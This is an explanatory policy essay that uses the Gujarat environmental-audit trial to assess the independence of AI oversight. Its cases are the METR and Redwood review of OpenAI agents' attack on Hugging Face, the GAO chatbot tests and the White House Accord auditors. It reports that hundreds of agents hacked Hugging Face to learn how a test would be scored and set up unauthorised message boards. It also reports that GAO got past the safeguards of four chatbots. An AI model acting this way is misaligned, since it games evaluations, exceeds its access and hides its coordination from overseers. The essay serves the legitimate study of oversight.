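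The best evidence on payment comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules otherwise looked strict. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could decertify any who filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

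Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years, working with the regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions and chose half at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements.
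- A separate technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a recheck.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often just below it. Some audits cost less than taking the measurements would have, so some auditors probably made up their numbers. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

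Plants under the new system also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the usual spread in the readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so their trial can't show how much each one contributed. They do have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own.

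Apart from payment, the old system did fairly well on the questions above. Regulations fixed the format of the audit, plants had to admit an auditor, and the regulator received every report and could close a plant that broke the rules. But plants chose and paid their auditors, which made these safeguards nearly useless. The regulator trusted the audits so little that its staff reviewed them mostly as a formality.

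An example shows why the regulator's attitude made sense. Suppose one system in ten has faulty safety controls, and auditors never fail a sound system. If an honest auditor passes one in ten faulty systems, a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 1%. If an auditor who wants repeat business passes eight in ten, a pass lowers it only to about 8%.

### The review of the Hugging Face breach

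Two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August 2026 to review the breach. They took no fee, according to Greenblatt, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records. The free access is a weaker conflict of interest than a fee, because the reviewers could use it only for the review.

OpenAI had much more control over the scope. The formal review period began on 26 June, although press accounts, including *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), give it as 7 to 13 July. Nearly all the records the reviewers saw dated from 7 July or later. The formal period excluded the sighting in May. It included the June advice to let the test continue, but the agreed questions covered the agents' behaviour and left out OpenAI's safeguards, its own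 investigation and its planned repairs. The reviewers therefore could not investigate why OpenAI had taken 55 days to contain its agents.

METR described a fuller investigation the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, that investigation would have covered whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would fix the causes. The agreement included neither question.

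OpenAI also controlled the reviewers' access. They could ask for records but not search the company's systems themselves, and they couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI was generous within these limits, sharing about 1,300 full transcripts and making nine researchers available for detailed conversations.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. It allowed at most 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the reviewers' private report to the company had more than 100. The reviewers kept the right to state whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions without disclosing it in the text, and they said it had not. This is a useful protection because readers can at least tell when missing information matters.

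The review was useful even on these terms. The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They also corrected a common explanation of the motive. The agents had already worked out how to produce answers to the test and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be scored, so hiding the answers better would not have stopped them.

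In a footnote, the reviewers write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for disclosing the pressure. But unpaid reviewers who need to be invited back have a reason to be lenient, much like the auditors in Gujarat, who wanted to be hired again.

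The reviewers also depended on OpenAI for much of their analysis. They had far too many records to read in six days, so they delegated that work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often accepted the agents' own view of events. The reviewers did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had. A model from another company would have avoided this conflict of interest, though OpenAI might not have wanted to share its records with a competitor's model.

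Some of what the review left out became public anyway. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, *The New York Times* reported on 29 September, citing company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security months before the breach. Newspapers choose what to investigate and don't need a developer's permission to publish, but they get inside information only if somebody leaks it.

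### What each delay bought

| Monitor | Date of the events or tests | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 25–28 July 2026 | By 5 August | At most 8 days |
| METR and Redwood | Mainly 7–13 July | 26 August | 44 days |
| US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Spring 2026 | 18 November | 5 to 8 months |

The UK institute is part of the government, so it does not need developers' money, but it still needs their goodwill to examine unreleased models. Its fast report covered unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing. Eight days is enough to establish what happened, but usually not why. The speed was useful because the Hugging Face investigation was still under way. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood could cite the report as evidence that other companies' agents had also set up unauthorised message boards.

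METR and Redwood arrived at OpenAI 16 days after the breach ended and planned to stay for two days. They started with about 285 transcripts. OpenAI invited them back twice, and the later visits more than quadrupled that number and led to major revisions. If they had published after the first visit, their report could have come out in early August, but with much weaker evidence. The extra weeks made other developers wait longer for the lessons but did not prolong the danger from the breach, because OpenAI had contained the agents before the reviewers arrived.

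GAO, which audits the government for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk reports that its investigators spent under 12 hours testing each one, got past the safeguards on all four and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable. The companies responded in writing, and GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one moment, were too few for statistical significance and could not show which company's safeguards were best.

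The checking and the replies made the report more reliable. However, it was dated 16 October and released 33 days later, and that delay added nothing obvious to the analysis. By November the companies had also had time to change their models and safeguards. The date when GAO told the companies about the weaknesses matters more for safety, and it may have been much earlier.

GAO does best on the four questions. Taxpayers fund it, it designed its own tests, it needed no developer's permission to use a public chatbot, and it published under its own name. GAO was the most independent monitor in these cases, but it had the least access, because its approach works only for products already on sale. It could not have found OpenAI's agents in an internal test. METR and Redwood could read the agents' reasoning because they had accepted OpenAI's terms.

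METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder. The US National Transportation Safety Board already reports on air accidents in two steps, usually publishing a preliminary report within about a month and a final one a year or more later. It can't order changes, but the transportation department has 90 days to answer its recommendations and must give reasons for any it rejects. AI monitors could have a similar arrangement, under which developers would have to respond to findings but could still reject recommendations.

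### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An evaluator already inside doesn't have to negotiate access after something goes wrong. METR and Redwood reached OpenAI 64 days after the May sighting. Several OpenAI researchers then told them that models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. An evaluator already working at OpenAI might have heard about this in June, and would have had less interest than the research team in finishing the hacking test.

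Working so closely with a company also makes it harder to criticise. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors cannot remain impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Rotating evaluators may help, but Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting.

The pledges make access easier, but independence also depends on who can replace an evaluator and whether the evaluator can examine any internal test. An evaluator should also be able to contact an outside authority without asking the developer. Otherwise, someone who had raised the alarm at OpenAI in June might have been reporting to the same people who let the test continue. Congress could set these terms by law, and AP lists continuous independent evaluation of frontier models among the leading proposals in Congress.

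### Auditors under the White House Accord

The companies that signed the Accord met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA. They also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for a board committee to meet by then to review compliance. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company settles the standards the auditor is supposed to check.

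Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then approve them, or accept a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and might benefit from stricter rules on who can audit, but her criticism is still right. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

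| Monitor | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who grants access | Who controls publication | Must anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old system | The plant | Regulations | The plant, as the law requires | The regulator receives the report | No, but the regulator can close the plant |
| METR and Redwood | No fee; OpenAI gave free model access | OpenAI, by agreement | OpenAI | The reviewers, subject to OpenAI's redactions | No |
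| UK institute | Taxpayers | The institute | Developers, for unreleased models | The institute | No |
| GAO | Taxpayers | GAO, at a senator's request | No permission needed for public chatbots | GAO | No |
| Accord auditors | The company | The Accord in outline, the company in detail | The company | The company's board committee receives the report | The company promises to fix problems, with no announced penalty |

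The Accord's system resembles Gujarat's before the reform, except that it has no regulator with the power to shut a plant. Oversight by a board committee may be enough when a repair is cheap, but when the auditor recommends delaying a profitable model, the committee will have to weigh that finding against the interests of the company it serves.

Illinois will require audits from 2028. California has passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. A register of approved auditors can keep out firms that don't understand the technology, which is useful in a new market, but certification didn't ensure that auditors in Gujarat were honest. California's process would do more to keep auditors honest if the state also assigned them or rechecked some of their work.

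### How much of the Gujarat reform would work for AI

Paying auditors from a central fund is the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay a levy into a fund they don't control, which could hire the auditors. This would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

Random assignment is harder because few auditors have the necessary skills. Desai thinks the work needs both technical evaluators, who understand models and possible attacks, and assurance professionals, who know how to test internal controls. Few firms are strong in both. An incompetent auditor chosen at random could be worse than a good one chosen by the developer, so the fund might have to assemble teams from several organisations. Because so few people are qualified, auditors may also hope to be hired by the company they are examining.

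President Trump made a broader version of this objection when he announced the Accord. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he said, according to Duball. The Hugging Face review suggests this is hard but possible, since three people learned a great deal in six days. But they had unusual cooperation from OpenAI and a lot of help from AI, and another company might offer neither.

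Rechecking would be the hardest part to transfer to AI. In Gujarat, a second team could return to the same chimney or drain, usually within a couple of weeks, and measure the same pollutant against a legal limit. AI safety has no equivalent unit of measurement, and a developer may have replaced or shut down the model before a second team arrives. A workable substitute would be to give a second team the same records and see whether it reaches the same conclusions. For this to work, developers would have to preserve models and logs after an incident, and someone other than the first auditor would have to choose which audits to repeat.

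As with fines for hiding incidents, the penalty for a false report can be smaller when exposure is more likely. If a contract is worth $2 million and a recheck has a 20% chance of exposing the auditor, the penalty has to exceed $10 million, which a small evaluator may not be able to pay. If a second team rechecked every audit and always found false reports, any penalty above $2 million would be enough. Rechecking every audit would be expensive for hundreds of factories but practical for six AI companies.

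The Gujarat results depended on a regulator that plants had reason to fear. More accurate audits of AI companies might have much less effect if nobody can penalise a company that fails one. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. The trial is good evidence that auditors respond to whoever hires and checks them, but there is no reason to expect another 80% fall in false reports.

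### Security and secrecy

Developers have good reasons to limit what monitors see. Each additional person with access to a model's weights increases the risk of a leak. A detailed report can help attackers or reveal valuable training methods to rivals. It can also provide evidence for lawsuits, and OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach.

Monitors have dealt with some of these concerns while still making their main results public. METR and Redwood worked on OpenAI's premises and gave it a fuller private report than the one they published. GAO withheld its investigators' prompts and methods and did not name the chatbots in its detailed findings.

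However, developers can also redact information for reasons other than security. OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, citing intellectual property. That may have been justified, but the information could help explain why the model behaved as it did, and outsiders can't judge whether it needed protection. An agency or a judge could review disputed redactions privately and decide whether each one protects a real secret or only the company's reputation.

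Developers might respond to tougher terms by inviting no reviewers. That is a serious problem while access is voluntary, and it is why the METR and Redwood reviewers worried about how their report would be received. A legal right of access would remove this problem and let reviewers write without thinking about the next invitation. But employees who must talk to an investigator, perhaps with a company lawyer in the room, may volunteer less than OpenAI's researchers did. Air-accident investigators have found a reasonable compromise. They can subpoena evidence, but they also invite the manufacturer's engineers to help establish the facts, and then write the conclusions without them.
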